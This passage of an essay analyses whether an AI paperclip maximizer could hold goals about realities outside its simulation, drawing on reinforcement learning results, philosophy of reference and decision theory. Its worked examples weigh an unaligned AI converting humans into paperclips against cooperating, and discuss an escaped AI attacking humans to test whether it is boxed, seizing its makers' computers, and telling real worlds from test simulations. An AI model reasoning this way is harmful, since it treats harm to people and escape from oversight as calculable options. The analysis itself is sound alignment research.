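Kosoy also proves an upper limit on the regret left by this kind of testing when the agent can see which state it is in but not what that state is worth. Her example is a robot that sorts gold and silver balls by weight. It can tell gold from silver at a glance, but it doesn't know which metal is heavier until it weighs a ball of each. Once γ is close enough to 1, the average regret per round is at most a constant times the cube root of (1 − γ) × ln(1/(1 − γ)). When the agent can see its rewards, the corresponding limit has a square root instead. If 1 − γ is one in a million,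 these roots are about 0.024 and 0.004, ignoring constants. Both limits go to zero as γ approaches 1, so the robot does learn, but the guarantee is weaker when it can't see the reward, and weaker still if each test takes a long time. The proof also assumes that no action does permanent damage.

### Goals that outlast the agent

That assumption rules out death, and so does the idea that the agent acts and observes forever. Kosoy gives the example of a bodyguard robot whose main purpose is to keep someone alive. If the robot can only stop an assassin's bullets with its own body, it may be right to do so. But once it is destroyed, it will never find out whether the person escaped.

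One way to include death is to add a special observation that the agent never receives while it is alive and always receives once it is dead. The same observations then follow every death, so all deaths are one instrumental state and have the same reward. A robot bodyguard therefore can't count its own death as better if the person it protects lives than if that person is killed too, though this difference is what a bodyguard should care about.

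Kosoy also considers treating the dead agent as a ghost that can still watch the world but can't affect it. An AI that monitors a room through a camera might expect the video to carry on after its shutdown, since that is a simple continuation of what it has seen so far. This would make deaths distinguishable again. But she regards this approach as fragile and unlikely to guarantee reasonable behaviour.

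Her other solution is to allow unobservable rewards again. Many different dead states can then have the same blank observation but different rewards, and the robot can sacrifice itself to reach one of the better ones. This handles the problem easily, but the agent is no longer guaranteed to learn to act well. Once dead, the robot, like the agent with the blank screen, has to rely on what it believed beforehand.

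Untestable rewards are hard to dismiss as simply defective, because someone who buys life insurance for their children is also paying for an outcome they will never be able to check. In Yudkowsky's spaceship example, the person is still alive but can't check the outcome either. In both cases, though, people have good evidence before they act. They have seen insurers pay other families, and they can test spaceships on shorter journeys. But they have no similar cases to learn from about what happens outside a simulation.

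Kosoy suggests that an agent could sometimes rely on an adviser when it can't test something itself. Its rewards would be testable for as long as it lived, but it would rely on someone it trusted before doing anything irreversible. She thinks learning guarantees are plausible in this setting, though she leaves the proof for later. She also speculates that people who give their lives for others are following similar advice from their society. That could explain why one person might do it, but not why all of humanity would, since nobody would be left to advise it. An agent in a simulation has much the same problem with outer realities, because any adviser it can consult is probably inside the simulation too.

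### Hidden rewards in machine learning

Machine learning researchers have studied hidden rewards for more practical reasons. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) describes a household robot that learns from its owner's approval and from sensors around the home. If the robot spills water while the owner is out, nobody will scold it, but the spill is just as bad. The paper starts from the Markov decision process, a standard model in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. It adds a monitor, a separate process that determines whether the agent sees its reward. The agent's task is still to maximise the real reward, whether or not it sees it.

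One experiment compared several learning methods on a grid of nine cells. An agent gained 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 10 for stepping on a penalty cell. In one version, it could see its reward only if it asked for monitoring, which lost it 0.2 points each time. An agent that treated a missing reward as zero learned to walk straight across the penalty cells without asking. Another ignored every step with a missing reward and ended up asking for monitoring all the time. The successful agent kept a running average of the rewards seen for each cell and action, and used it whenever the real reward was hidden. It learned to take the best route without asking for monitoring.

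Over 100 runs, the agent with hidden rewards needed an average of 445 steps to learn, compared with 353 for an agent that always saw its reward. When the researchers added random noise to the rewards, the averages rose to 9,793 steps with hidden rewards and 5,686 without, but every run succeeded. Parisi and colleagues prove that their method always finds an optimal policy if the agent can keep returning to every situation, every reward is visible at least some of the time, and the monitor never shows a false reward.

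If some rewards are never visible, this guarantee no longer applies. Parisi and colleagues call two problems indistinguishable if they give the same probability to everything the agent could observe, whatever it does. A problem is solvable if one policy is best for every problem that is indistinguishable from it. Otherwise it is unsolvable, and it is hopeless if the agent can learn nothing about the environment's rewards. The two buttons with a blank screen come closest to a hopeless problem, but there the agent knows what each state is worth and can't see which one it is in. The household robot can see its surroundings but doesn't know what they are worth.

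An agent that can never observe a reward can assume the worst about it. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that can go right to a snake, up to some gold bars, or left to something it will never see, which is either another snake or a treasure worth more than the gold. After trying for long enough to find out which, the agent gives up and takes the gold. The paper's algorithm spends some episodes looking for rewards it hasn't yet seen, and in the others it treats those rewards as the lowest possible.

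On a grid where some cells had a hidden penalty of 10, this algorithm learned to avoid those cells and reach the treasure, even when the monitor revealed the other rewards only 5% of the time. The best earlier method kept visiting the cells with the hidden penalty. Across 48 benchmark problems, the new algorithm did better on 43 and about equally well on the other five. But pessimism was the right assumption about the hidden penalties because the researchers had given those cells the lowest reward in the task. If the snake example really had a treasure on the left, the cautious agent would still have chosen the gold.

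A pessimistic agent judges each action by its worst case. Suppose it has an all-layers goal, and every action might make an unobservable outer reality better or worse, within the same limits. The worst case outside is then equally bad for every action, so it doesn't affect the agent's choice, and the agent behaves as if it had an own-layer goal.

Another response is to generalise from the rewards an agent can see to those it can't. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, trained a plant-watering robot that could see its rewards only in the left half of a room. In principle the problem is unsolvable, because the robot cannot learn from its observations whether to water the plants on the right. But its neural network treated similar plants alike, and the robot watered both halves about equally well.

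The researchers then put cacti in the unmonitored half, where watering them carried a penalty that the robot never saw. The robot watered them about as often as the other plants, even though its input marked them as different. In a later experiment with several unfamiliar plants, it watered one kind an average of 4 times per episode, compared with 3.3 for ordinary plants in the monitored half. The figure for the unfamiliar plant varied widely between runs. To make the robot more cautious, the researchers trained 500 models of the reward and optimised for those that predicted lower rewards. The robot then watered that plant about a fifth as often, and watered ordinary plants slightly more than before.

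The robot's success in the first room therefore depended on how the researchers had furnished it. Its network guessed about the plants on the right in the same way it later guessed about the cacti, and the robot could not have learned from any observation which guess was correct. An agent might likewise extend its liking for paperclips to an outer reality, but that extension would not be evidence about what is good or bad there.

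### Which outer realities are testable

Whether an agent can learn to serve an outer reality depends on whether that reality could ever affect what the agent observes. If the makers of a simulation might send a message, repair a visible fault or reward good behaviour, then the agent should expect different observations in a world with makers than in one without them. The signal can be as rare and ambiguous as the clicks. A goal that depends on such makers can be testable even if the agent never carries out the test.

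However, a signal lets the agent test only the facts that affect it. If the makers send the same message whether there are a thousand paperclips in their world or none, the agent can learn that the makers exist, but not whether their world contains paperclips. If a world without makers produced the same messages with the same probabilities, the two worlds would be the same instrumental state, and a testable reward could not distinguish them. Kosoy's instrumental rewards therefore cannot express a preference for real paperclips in the makers' world, rather than for the observations that usually go with them.

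The timing of the signal also matters. An agent could test whether the makers will release it within a thousand years by cooperating and waiting. But "the makers will release me one day" has no deadline. For the first billion years, a world in which they release the agent after a billion years looks exactly like one in which they never do, and the same is true for any later date. A goal worth 1 if the makers ever release the agent and 0 if they never do violates the continuity condition, and no experiment that is certain to end can estimate it.

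Other tests are possible but disastrous. The escaped AI in the short story could test whether it is in a box by attacking the humans and seeing if its creators switch it off, but if they did, it could not learn the result.

If the outer reality never interferes, every experiment has the same outcome whatever is happening outside. A goal about that reality is like Alice's concern for the monster. An agent can hold such a goal consistently, and its prior may favour one action over another, but it can't learn from experience whether that action was right. An outermost-only goal always has this problem to some extent, since even an agent that had escaped several simulations could not rule out one more layer that never sends a signal.

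## What an agent inside a world can mean by "outside"

An agent that wants paperclips in the world outside its simulation has to mean something by "paperclips" and "the world outside", even though it learned both expressions inside the simulation. In 1981 the philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument that makes this look difficult. He was arguing against scepticism about the external world, but the argument applies to goals as well as beliefs.

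### Putnam's brain in a vat

Putnam imagines a brain that has spent its whole life in a vat, connected to a computer that gives it the experiences of an ordinary person with a body. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism and Content Externalism*, no evil neuroscientist or renegade machine put the brain there in his version. A sceptic would ask how you know that you are not such a brain. Putnam answers that you can rule it out just by thinking about what your words refer to.

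His starting point is that resemblance is not enough for reference. Suppose there are no trees on Mars, and a Martian sees a blob of paint that happens to look like one. The Martian's mental image may be exactly like yours, but Putnam thinks it doesn't represent a tree, because no tree had any part in causing it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument* calls the general principle behind this a causal constraint, and it is the main premise of the argument:

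1. A term refers to an object only if there is an appropriate causal connection between them.
2. A lifelong brain in a vat has no such connection to real brains or real vats, since it has only ever dealt with the ones in its simulation.
3. Its words "brain" and "vat" therefore do not refer to real brains and vats.
4. My words "brain" and "vat" do refer to real brains and vats.
5. Therefore I am not a lifelong brain in a vat.

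The fourth step can look like cheating, because the brain in the vat would say the same thing. The usual defence is that "vat" refers to vats in whatever language I am speaking, so I can assert the step without first checking whether I am in a vat.

The chapter *Brains in vats, causal constraints on reference and semantic externalism* (2016) argues that the best version of the argument needs only the causal constraint. Philosophers often assume that the argument depends on semantic externalism, the view that what a word means is partly constituted by the speaker's surroundings. The argument is harder to avoid if it needs only the constraint, since someone can accept the constraint without accepting a whole theory of meaning.

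Only the first three steps apply to a paperclip maximizer. If it has spent its whole existence in a simulation, every paperclip it has ever handled was simulated. By the causal constraint, its word "paperclip" refers to those and not to the paperclips in its makers' world. If it said it wanted to fill the outer reality with paperclips, it would not mean anything its makers would call a paperclip.

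However, an artificial agent has makers who might connect its words to things outside its world, whereas Putnam removed the neuroscientists who might have done this for the brain in his story. Engineers who had used real paperclips chose the word, and perhaps supplied the pictures and descriptions from which the agent learned it. A causal chain therefore runs from the paperclips in their world to the agent's goal. The constraint doesn't specify what makes a connection "appropriate", so it is unclear whether this one qualifies. But we refer to Aristotle through a long chain of other speakers, so it would be odd to rule this chain out in advance.

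### Words that keep their meaning

Chalmers (2003), in *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, accepts that Putnam may be right about "brain" and "vat" but denies that this settles much. Some words change what they refer to when the speaker's surroundings change. In the standard example, "water" refers to H₂O on Earth, but on an imaginary Twin Earth, where the seas are full of a different liquid that looks and tastes the same, it refers to that liquid. "Hair" works the same way, and so do names such as "Tucson". But "friend", "philosopher", "action" and "computer", which Chalmers calls semantically neutral, seem to mean the same thing on both planets.

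Chalmers restates the sceptic's hypothesis in neutral words. He defines being "envatted" as having a mind that receives its inputs from, and sends its outputs to, an artificial computer simulation of a world. A lifelong brain in a vat can correctly think that it is envatted, even if it can't correctly think that it is a brain in a vat. He concludes that Putnam's argument is a red herring.

An agent can use a description to refer to an outer reality it has never perceived. "Whatever runs this world" picks something out by its role, just as "whoever committed the murder" does before a detective has a suspect. The description may even meet the causal constraint. If the agent is in a simulation, the computer outside causes everything the agent perceives, which is a closer causal connection than we have with Aristotle, whom we can still refer to. "The world that contains that computer" then refers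 to the outer reality as a whole. If the agent isn't in a simulation, both descriptions refer to nothing, but the agent can still understand them, as people can understand a question about ghosts.

A causal connection may not be enough, though. Chalmers points out that the word "phlogiston", chemists' name for a substance they thought escaped during burning, referred to nothing, even though they had many causal interactions with fire. For this reason, he doesn't rest his own case on a causal theory of reference.

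So an agent can probably mean something by "outside". "Paperclip" is less straightforward. If it works like "water", it refers to whatever kind of thing the agent has been calling a paperclip. If it means "a device that holds sheets of paper together", more of its meaning carries over to the outside world, because "device" and "holds together" look fairly neutral. But "paper" names a material, and the makers may have nothing that the agent would recognise as paper. A definition could replace "paper" with something like "thin sheets that people write on", and keep replacing words until only neutral ones were left, but people who give an AI a goal about paperclips are unlikely to have gone that far.

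### Are simulated paperclips real?

Chalmers argues that a lifelong inhabitant of a simulation has mostly true beliefs about ordinary things, and that its tables and chairs are real objects made of bits. If he is right, a maximizer that discovered it was in a simulation could still believe it had made real paperclips. If nothing in a simulation were real, it would have never made any, which would give it a reason to care about base reality.

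Chalmers considers three hypotheses, none of which we can conclusively rule out: that physical processes consist of computations at a level below quarks and electrons, that beings outside our space and time created our universe, and that our minds lie outside physical space but interact with it, roughly as Descartes believed. None of these would give us reason to conclude that there are no chairs. If physicists found a layer of bits beneath electrons, we would say that electrons are made of bits, just as we say that molecules are made of atoms. Chalmers then combines the three hypotheses and adds that the creators designed the computation as a simulation of a world. The result, he argues, is the hypothesis that we are envatted. If the combined hypothesis gives us no reason to deny that chairs exist, then neither would discovering that we live in a simulation.

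Chalmers uses two principles to answer the objection that a simulated storm gets nobody wet. The first is that any computation detailed enough to simulate all of physics could turn out to be what underlies real physics, since it has an element for every particle and those elements interact as the particles do. The second is that if a computation can underlie physics, it doesn't matter what carries it out or why someone built it. He adds that the computation must have the right causal connection to someone's experiences, and that without one it is only a simulation.

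Whether simulated things count as real also depends on who is speaking. Suppose we build a simulation containing an agent that makes paperclips. We would call them virtual, but in the agent's language they are paperclips, and it is right to say that it has made some. If we found out that we were in a simulation ourselves, we would learn that real paperclips are made of bits. We wouldn't have to conclude that ours were fake, though people in the next world up might call them virtual.

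In *The Simulation Hypothesis* (2024), a reply to critics of his book *Reality+*, Chalmers still holds that the objects around us are real if we are in a simulation, and reports that Terry Horgan and Christopher Peacocke argue against this. In *Virtual Realism* (2019), Beisbart disputes the related claim that objects in virtual reality are real digital objects. He argues that if the claim were right, it should also apply to scientific simulations, including the galaxies that astronomers simulate. Requiring a connection to someone's experiences might exclude the galaxies, but it would also make a simulated object's reality depend on whether anyone is connected to the computer, which is strange if the object is supposed to be as real as a chair.

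If Chalmers is right, an agent with an own-layer goal has no reason to be disappointed to learn that it lives in a simulation, because its paperclips are still real paperclips. An agent that wanted to get out only because it thought they were fake would be making a philosophical error.

The question becomes more awkward if the makers of such an agent let it out. Chalmers considers the reverse case, in which someone who has lived an ordinary life was put into a simulation yesterday without noticing. This person seems to be in a Las Vegas casino and believes they are, but the belief is false because their idea of Las Vegas comes from the city outside the simulation. If they had spent their whole life in the simulation, the same belief could have been true.

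An AI that grew up in a simulation gets its concept of paperclips from the simulated ones. If it reaches its makers' world, the steel paperclips there may be only lookalikes by its own standards. To make more of what it has always called paperclips, it might have to take over the makers' computers and run more simulations, with itself or someone else connected to them. For an AI that learned about paperclips in the real world and was then moved into a test, the paperclips in the test would not count. This case is closer to the short story, where humans built the AI. If that AI learned the word from their world, it has a reason, unrelated to the off switch, to care whether it is in a box.

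### An outer reality without iron

One reader of the short story suggested that a paperclip might have to be at least 90% iron, and that the makers' world might have no iron. The goal would then still be meaningful, but nothing in that world could satisfy it, just as nobody could collect kangaroos on the Moon.

This can change a decision. In the earlier example, cooperating was attractive only because of the 10% chance of 1,000 paperclips outside, and without iron that reward disappears. The all-layers agent now expects 100 paperclips from converting everything and 60 from cooperating. The outermost-only agent gets nothing if it is in a simulation, so it expects 0.9 × 100 = 90 from converting everything and 0.9 × 60 = 54 from cooperating. Both agents therefore convert everything, including the humans.

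But an agent wouldn't know whether the makers have iron. Suppose it assigns probability q to their world being one where they could let it make paperclips. Cooperating is then worth 60 + 100q to the all-layers agent and 54 + 100q to the outermost-only agent. The first cooperates if q is above 40% and the second if q is above 36%. The reader assumed that q is low because the underlying physics is "likely" to be different. But makers often base a simulation on their own world, and ancestor simulations or tests of an AI before its release would probably contain iron because the makers' world does. A low q is much more plausible if the simulation is a mathematical curiosity.

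If Chalmers is right about words like "water", then "iron", as used by a lifelong inhabitant of a simulation, presumably refers to a substance made of bits. The makers may have a metal with 26 protons in each atom, but it would be a different substance that resembles the agent's iron. A strict reading of the 90% rule would therefore exclude the makers' paperclips, whatever their physics was like. To include them, the designer would have to define iron as anything with a certain structure, at any level of reality.

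The rule could fail even in the agent's own world. Chalmers discusses a kind of simulation that needs less computation because it keeps track of tables and books but not their particles, and handles observations through a microscope as special cases. He thinks its inhabitants would have real tables but false beliefs about physics. A maximizer in that world would have objects that look like paperclips and pass every test for iron, but they would contain no iron atoms, so by its own definition it would never have made a paperclip.

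### Moving a goal to a new world-model

So far the question has been what the agent's unchanged concepts apply to. But an agent that comes to believe in an outer reality also changes its world-model, and its old goal may not fit the new model. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis, an ontology being roughly a world-model. In his example, an agent that learned classical physics has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms. When the agent switches to quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and its new model may not include them. The agent then has to work out what it wants before it can make any plans.

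An agent would never face this problem if its goal were about its own inputs, because those stay the same when its model changes. For example, AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's idealised universal agent, maximises the reward signal it receives. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about changes in the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy that the agent might manipulate. A goal about inputs also couldn't be about an outer reality.

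He proposes to translate the goal instead. Each of his models has a finite number of hidden states. At every step the agent acts, the model moves to a new state with some probability, and that state determines the probabilities of what the agent observes. To translate a goal from the old model to the new one, we need a map φ that takes each new state to a probability distribution over the old ones. The utility of a new state s is then an average over old states t:

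U_new(s) = the sum, over every old state t, of φ(t given s) × U_old(t).

The hard part is choosing φ. De Blanc also uses a second map, from old states to new ones, and looks for the pair of maps with which each model best approximates the other. To predict the result of an action in the new model, we can translate the present state into the old model, predict the result there and translate it back. The answer should be close to the new model's direct prediction. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models' predictions of the agent's observations should also match closely. He measures each mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and chooses the maps that minimize the total.

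De Blanc tested the method on a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four positions, and it can move left or right. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. Most people would say that it should still go to the right end. The computer search began from random values and found several different solutions, so de Blanc took the best of ten runs. That solution matches each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, the second position to the old second, and the fourth to the old third. It splits the new middle position almost evenly between the old second and third, with probabilities of 0.503 and 0.496. The right end gets a utility of 1 and every other position gets 0, so the agent's goal is still to stand at the right end.

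The split would matter for a different goal. If standing in the old third position were worth 10 to the agent, the new fourth position would be worth 10 and the new middle one about 5. De Blanc observes that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the original information. This is true for most positions, but the new middle one comes back as itself with a probability of only 0.276 and is more likely to come back as either of its neighbours.

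De Blanc acknowledges that the method is ad hoc, works only for finite models in which the agent keeps the same sensors and actions, and takes too much computation for large models. He leaves open how to handle continuous models or time steps of different sizes.

A small invented example shows how the method would treat an outer reality. Suppose the old model has two states, one with a paperclip in the agent's world and one without. The new model adds an outer reality that may or may not contain its own paperclip, so there are now four states. The agent can see the local paperclip but never the outer one, and the outer one has no effect on the agent's world. The natural map ignores the outer paperclip and pairs both new states that have a local paperclip with the old state that had one. The two models then agree perfectly about what the agent will observe. Both new states with a local paperclip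 get a utility of 1, and the outer paperclip adds no utility. The translation has turned the agent's goal about "the universe" into an own-layer goal.

This result follows from the choice of criterion, which looks for parts of the new model that behave like the old one. A programmer could reasonably object that the old model was meant to cover everything that exists, so the new goal should too. De Blanc's method cannot take that intention into account, because the model does not include what its states were supposed to stand for. As an alternative, he suggests using a single large model, specifying utilities for only some of its states, and having the agent generalise to the others. But the agent would then need a rule for generalising, and that rule would determine whether paperclips outside count.

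### If the layers never end

Unlike "whatever runs this world", "the outermost reality" refers to nothing if the layers never end. It would still be an objective fact that every reality was a simulation inside a larger one, and any particular layer might be full of paperclips.

Whether there is an outermost world is easy to confuse with whether physics has a lowest level. Physicists might keep finding smaller particles forever in a universe that nobody is simulating, or they might find a lowest level in one that somebody is. Chalmers says that the bits beneath our physics might depend on something more basic, and that it makes no difference to his argument what this is. An outermost-only goal is about whether a world has makers, so it could have a definite target even if matter had no smallest parts.

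A failed description doesn't have to stop the agent from choosing. Suppose it thinks there is a 2% chance that the layers never end, and its designers have decided to score that case as zero. Every option then scores the same in that case, so the agent chooses based on the other 98%. Any other fixed score would lead to the same choices, as long as nothing the agent does changes the 2%. Only an agent certain of endless layers would be indifferent between all its options. The all-layers goal still has the problem of infinite totals, unless it gives distant layers less weight.

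Requiring the agent to calculate the utility of a complete world creates a further problem. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski (2020) rejects a common view of rational agents that he calls reductive utility. On this view, a possible world is a complete physical configuration of the universe, and a rational agent's utility function gives each world a number. The function must also be computable, meaning that a program could take a complete description of a world, calculate its utility to any accuracy we like, and stop.

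A program that must stop can read only a finite part of the description, so the unread part can make only a small difference to the answer. This rules out the utility function in Demski's example, where you get 10 if you ever press a button and −10 if you never do, and you can always put it off until tomorrow. A program can read through the history of the world day by day until it finds the press. But if you never press the button, no finite amount of reading can confirm that, because a press could still come later.

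The same thing happens with a goal that concerns only the outermost layer. A complete description of reality could start with the agent's own layer and work outwards, with a 0 for every layer that has a simulator and a 1 for the first that doesn't. To count the outermost layer's paperclips, a program has to find the 1. If the layers never end, the description is an endless row of zeros, and the program runs forever. The goal therefore isn't computable if endless layers are possible. If the agent could rule them out, the search would always finish, but there would be no limit on how long it could take.

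A defender of reductive utility might see this as a success, because the view excludes a goal that leads to paradoxes. Demski thinks that preferences like the one about the button may be legitimate, and if they are, we should give up the view. He later admitted in a comment that he had combined three separate points into a false dichotomy: we can define beliefs on events instead of complete worlds, we can do the same for utility, and uncomputable utility functions seem less strange once we do. Someone could therefore keep complete worlds and drop only the requirement of computability.

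### Valuing propositions instead of worlds

Demski recommends an alternative from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. In their theory, an agent assigns probabilities and utilities to propositions, such as "it will rain" or "my world is a simulation". The agent doesn't have to evaluate complete worlds, and the theory doesn't require that complete worlds exist.

Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, explains this with the example of a swim. You would like to swim with friends, but how much you would like it depends on whether you might get cramp, and how bad cramp would be depends on whether you might drown. In Bolker's version of the theory, any proposition, however detailed, divides into more detailed ones, so no proposition describes a single world completely.

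The theory's main rule is about combining propositions. If A and B can't both be true, then

U(A or B) = [P(A) × U(A) + P(B) × U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

The value of "A or B" is therefore the average of their values, weighted by how likely each is, so it always lies between them. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* (Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein, 2025) gives the example of someone who prefers the Museum of Jurassic Technology to the Getty Museum. This person should value visiting one or the other less than definitely visiting the Museum of Jurassic Technology, and more than definitely visiting the Getty. If the Museum of Jurassic Technology is worth 10, the Getty is worth 6, and the Getty is twice as likely, then "one or the other" is worth (10 + 2 × 6)/3, or about 7.3.

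Here is the all-layers paperclip agent again. It hasn't decided what to do, and gives "I cooperate" a probability of 50%. That divides into "I cooperate in a simulation", with a probability of 5% and a utility of 1,060, and "I cooperate in a world that isn't a simulation", with a probability of 45% and a utility of 60. By the averaging rule, cooperating is worth

(0.05 × 1,060 + 0.45 × 60) / 0.5 = 160,

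the same as before. The 1,060 can itself be an average. Perhaps the makers are equally likely to let the agent make 2,000 paperclips or none, so that cooperating in a simulation is worth either 2,060 or 60. The agent could go on to ask what the makers are like and what their world contains, but it can stop whenever it has estimates that are good enough to choose with. At no point does it need a complete description of the makers' world.

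This also helps with endless layers. Suppose the agent assigns probability ½ to endless layers, ¼ to its own layer being outermost, ⅛ to exactly one layer outside, and so on, halving each time. If it learns that its world is a simulation, it rules out the ¼ case, and the probability of endless layers rises to ½ ÷ ¾ = ⅔. If it then learns that the next world out is also a simulation, the probability rises to ½ ÷ ⅝ = ⅘. The agent can calculate these probabilities without searching an infinite row of zeros, and it can use them to estimate the value of each option even though its utility function on complete worlds would be uncomputable.

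Jeffrey and Bolker's decision theory has another advantage for goals about unseen realities. Savage's theory requires an agent to rank every possible assignment of consequences to states of the world. Herrmann and colleagues give the example of an act that leads to nuclear war if it rains and an alien invasion if it doesn't. A paperclip maximizer would have to rank an act that fills base reality with paperclips if a coin lands heads, even if it thinks such an act is impossible. In Jeffrey and Bolker's theory, the agent uses the probabilities it actually gives to propositions and never has to consider such imaginary bets. It can therefore have a preference about an outer reality without being able to imagine a bet that would reveal that preference.

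But the agent must think the outer reality is possible, because the theory leaves out any proposition the agent is certain is false. In this theory, someone who is sure there are no ghosts has no preference about whether ghosts are happy, though we saw that such a preference makes sense in ordinary language. Similarly, an agent that was certain its world was not a simulation couldn't care about the simulation's makers, even conditionally. This limitation is probably minor, since few agents should be certain of that.

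Some decision theorists object that the theory evaluates an action by whether it is good news, rather than by what it causes. Broome thinks this objection may count against it as a theory of how to decide, but not as a theory of what is valuable, which is how this section uses it.

In a published review of Demski's essay, the reviewer agrees that ontological crises are a real problem, but finds only a hint of a solution in Jeffrey and Bolker's theory. The reviewer is also less impressed by how the theory handles uncomputable goals. The calculation with the layers worked because the probabilities halved in a simple pattern. In the reviewer's counterexample, someone picks a random computer program at the beginning of time and presses the button on the day the program stops, if it ever does. We can calculate the probability of a press on any given day, but no program can calculate the probability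 that the button is ever pressed. If the number of layers depended on a random program in the same way, an agent couldn't calculate the probability that there is an outermost one. Demski's preferred version relies on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to unproven mathematical claims. He concedes that an agent using it might put off pressing the button forever while always believing that it would eventually press it. The reviewer doubts that we need uncomputable goals and points to infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory that handles changing world-models and keeps utility functions but has its own restrictions.

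The reviewer says that a complete solution for changing world-models would have to specify the language in which the agent forms its propositions and how their values change as it learns, and then prove that agents built this way behave well. For outer realities, choosing a language again raises the question of what counts as a "paperclip". An agent can give a high value to the proposition that the makers' world contains a thousand paperclips, and the averaging rule will keep that value consistent with its other values. But the rule doesn't determine whether a drawer full of plastic clips would make the proposition true.

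## When an unseen reality can change a decision

A paperclip maximizer could determine exactly what counts as a paperclip in its makers' world and still have no reason to behave differently. That depends mostly on how its actions might affect that world.

### Outer realities the agent cannot affect

In the earlier example, an agent could convert everything within reach, including humans, into 100 paperclips, or cooperate with the humans and make 60. Suppose it again gives a 10% probability to being in a simulation, but now believes that the makers' world, if there is one, contains 5,000 paperclips whatever the agent does. With an all-layers goal, the agent adds 10% of 5,000, or 500, to each option, so converting is worth 600 and cooperating 560. The added 500 doesn't affect the choice, because the difference is still 40, the same as for an agent that ignored the outside world.

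An outermost-only agent also adds 500 to each option. It counts its own paperclips only if its world isn't a simulation, so converting is worth 90 + 500 and cooperating 54 + 500. The 90 and 54 are 100 and 60 multiplied by 0.9, and multiplying both options by the same positive number doesn't change which is larger. The agent therefore acts as if it were certain that its own layer is the outermost. It would make the same choice if it were 99% sure of being in a simulation, because its own paperclips would then be worth 1 and 0.6.

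The two goals can still disagree if an action has different results in a simulation and in a real world. For example, an agent might be able to search for a bug that would let it make 600 paperclips if its world is simulated, but the search would leave it with only 60 if its world is real. An all-layers agent expects 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 600 = 114 local paperclips from the search, and prefers it to converting everything. An outermost-only agent counts only the 54 expected from a real world, so it converts everything instead. Neither agent can affect the outer reality here, and they disagree because the outermost-only agent doesn't value simulated paperclips.

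People have reasoned similarly about themselves. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, discusses the argument that people in a simulation can affect little beyond the computer they run on, while people in base reality might settle the universe. Suppose someone is 99% sure they are in a simulation. They could influence one planet if they are, and a million if the world is real. The real case contributes 10,000 planets to the expected total and the simulated case less than one, so they should act as if the world is real. Matolcsi calls this the exact inverse of Pascal's wager, because God almost certainly exists but the stakes are much higher if he doesn't. But he isn't convinced, because the simulation's makers might give people a tiny slice of their own universe, which could be vastly bigger than ours.

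### When the possibilities cancel

Now suppose the agent's actions could affect the makers' world, but the agent doesn't know how. The makers might reward it for sparing the humans or for killing them. Pascal's wager has the same difficulty, since a god might prefer unbelievers. If the two rewards are equally likely and equally large, they cancel, and the agent can again base its decision on local paperclips alone.

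Let r be the probability that the makers, if they exist, would reward cooperation with 1,000 paperclips in their world, and s the probability that they would give the same reward for converting everything. With a 10% chance of makers, the outside adds

0.1 × 1,000 × (r − s) = 100(r − s)

in favour of cooperating. Cooperating costs an all-layers agent 40 local paperclips, so it cooperates only if r exceeds s by more than 0.4. If the reward were a million paperclips, a difference of 0.0004 would be enough. The bigger the reward, the more exactly the possibilities have to cancel.

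An agent that knew nothing about its makers could reasonably treat r and s as equal, but people disagree about whether it would know anything about them. In *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, an online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Nate Soares argue that it wouldn't know enough to matter. They mainly criticise a plan to train an AI in a series of ever larger simulations, so that it is never sure it has reached the real world. They expect a smart AI to recognise the real world, because it would be the first place large enough to explain how the AI came to exist, and the first whose laws are simple enough to look like a whole world rather than a video game with an AI added to it.

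A superintelligence might still wonder about simulators beyond physics, but Yudkowsky and Soares see no particular reason why such simulators would favour AIs that treat humans well. An alien might instead be upset if the AI *didn't* kill the humans. The humans also control resources on the AI's home planet that would be very useful to it early on, so the AI would definitely give something up by sparing them.

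Matolcsi thinks the AI could make a better guess than this. Anyone who simulates Earth at the moment when humans build a powerful AI is presumably interested in that moment. The most likely simulators are a civilisation descended from humans and an AI that replaced one, and he thinks the human descendants have at least as good a reason to run such a simulation. The AI should therefore take the possibility of friendly simulators about as seriously as the possibility that humanity keeps control of its future. Nobody has an equally natural explanation for why simulators would reward an AI for killing people.

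A commenter extended this reasoning to animals, suggesting that if an AI should be kind to humans in case their descendants are watching, perhaps people should be kind to crows in case a civilisation descended from crows is watching. Matolcsi agrees that people should treat animals well, but finds the argument much weaker for crows. Many people now worry about losing to AI, and some might live to pay for the simulations, whereas no crow 50 million years ago worried about losing to the primates and wished that somebody would promise to simulate them.

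The difference between r and s therefore comes from knowing something about a specific group's motives. Matolcsi doesn't know what simulators would want from us. His only guess is that they want us to follow ordinary morality, and he finds it a little suspicious that believing in simulators would then make no practical difference. The AI's guess could also fail if it thinks of so many other reasons to simulate Earth that a successful humanity no longer stands out, though he considers this unlikely.

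### Rewards without a limit

An imbalance of 0.0004 was enough to change the decision when the reward was a million paperclips. With a trillion paperclips, an imbalance a million times smaller would be enough. Nothing the agent observes limits the size of an outer reality, so it can always consider a larger reward. De Blanc (2009) proved in *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* that this leads to a problem for a very general kind of agent.

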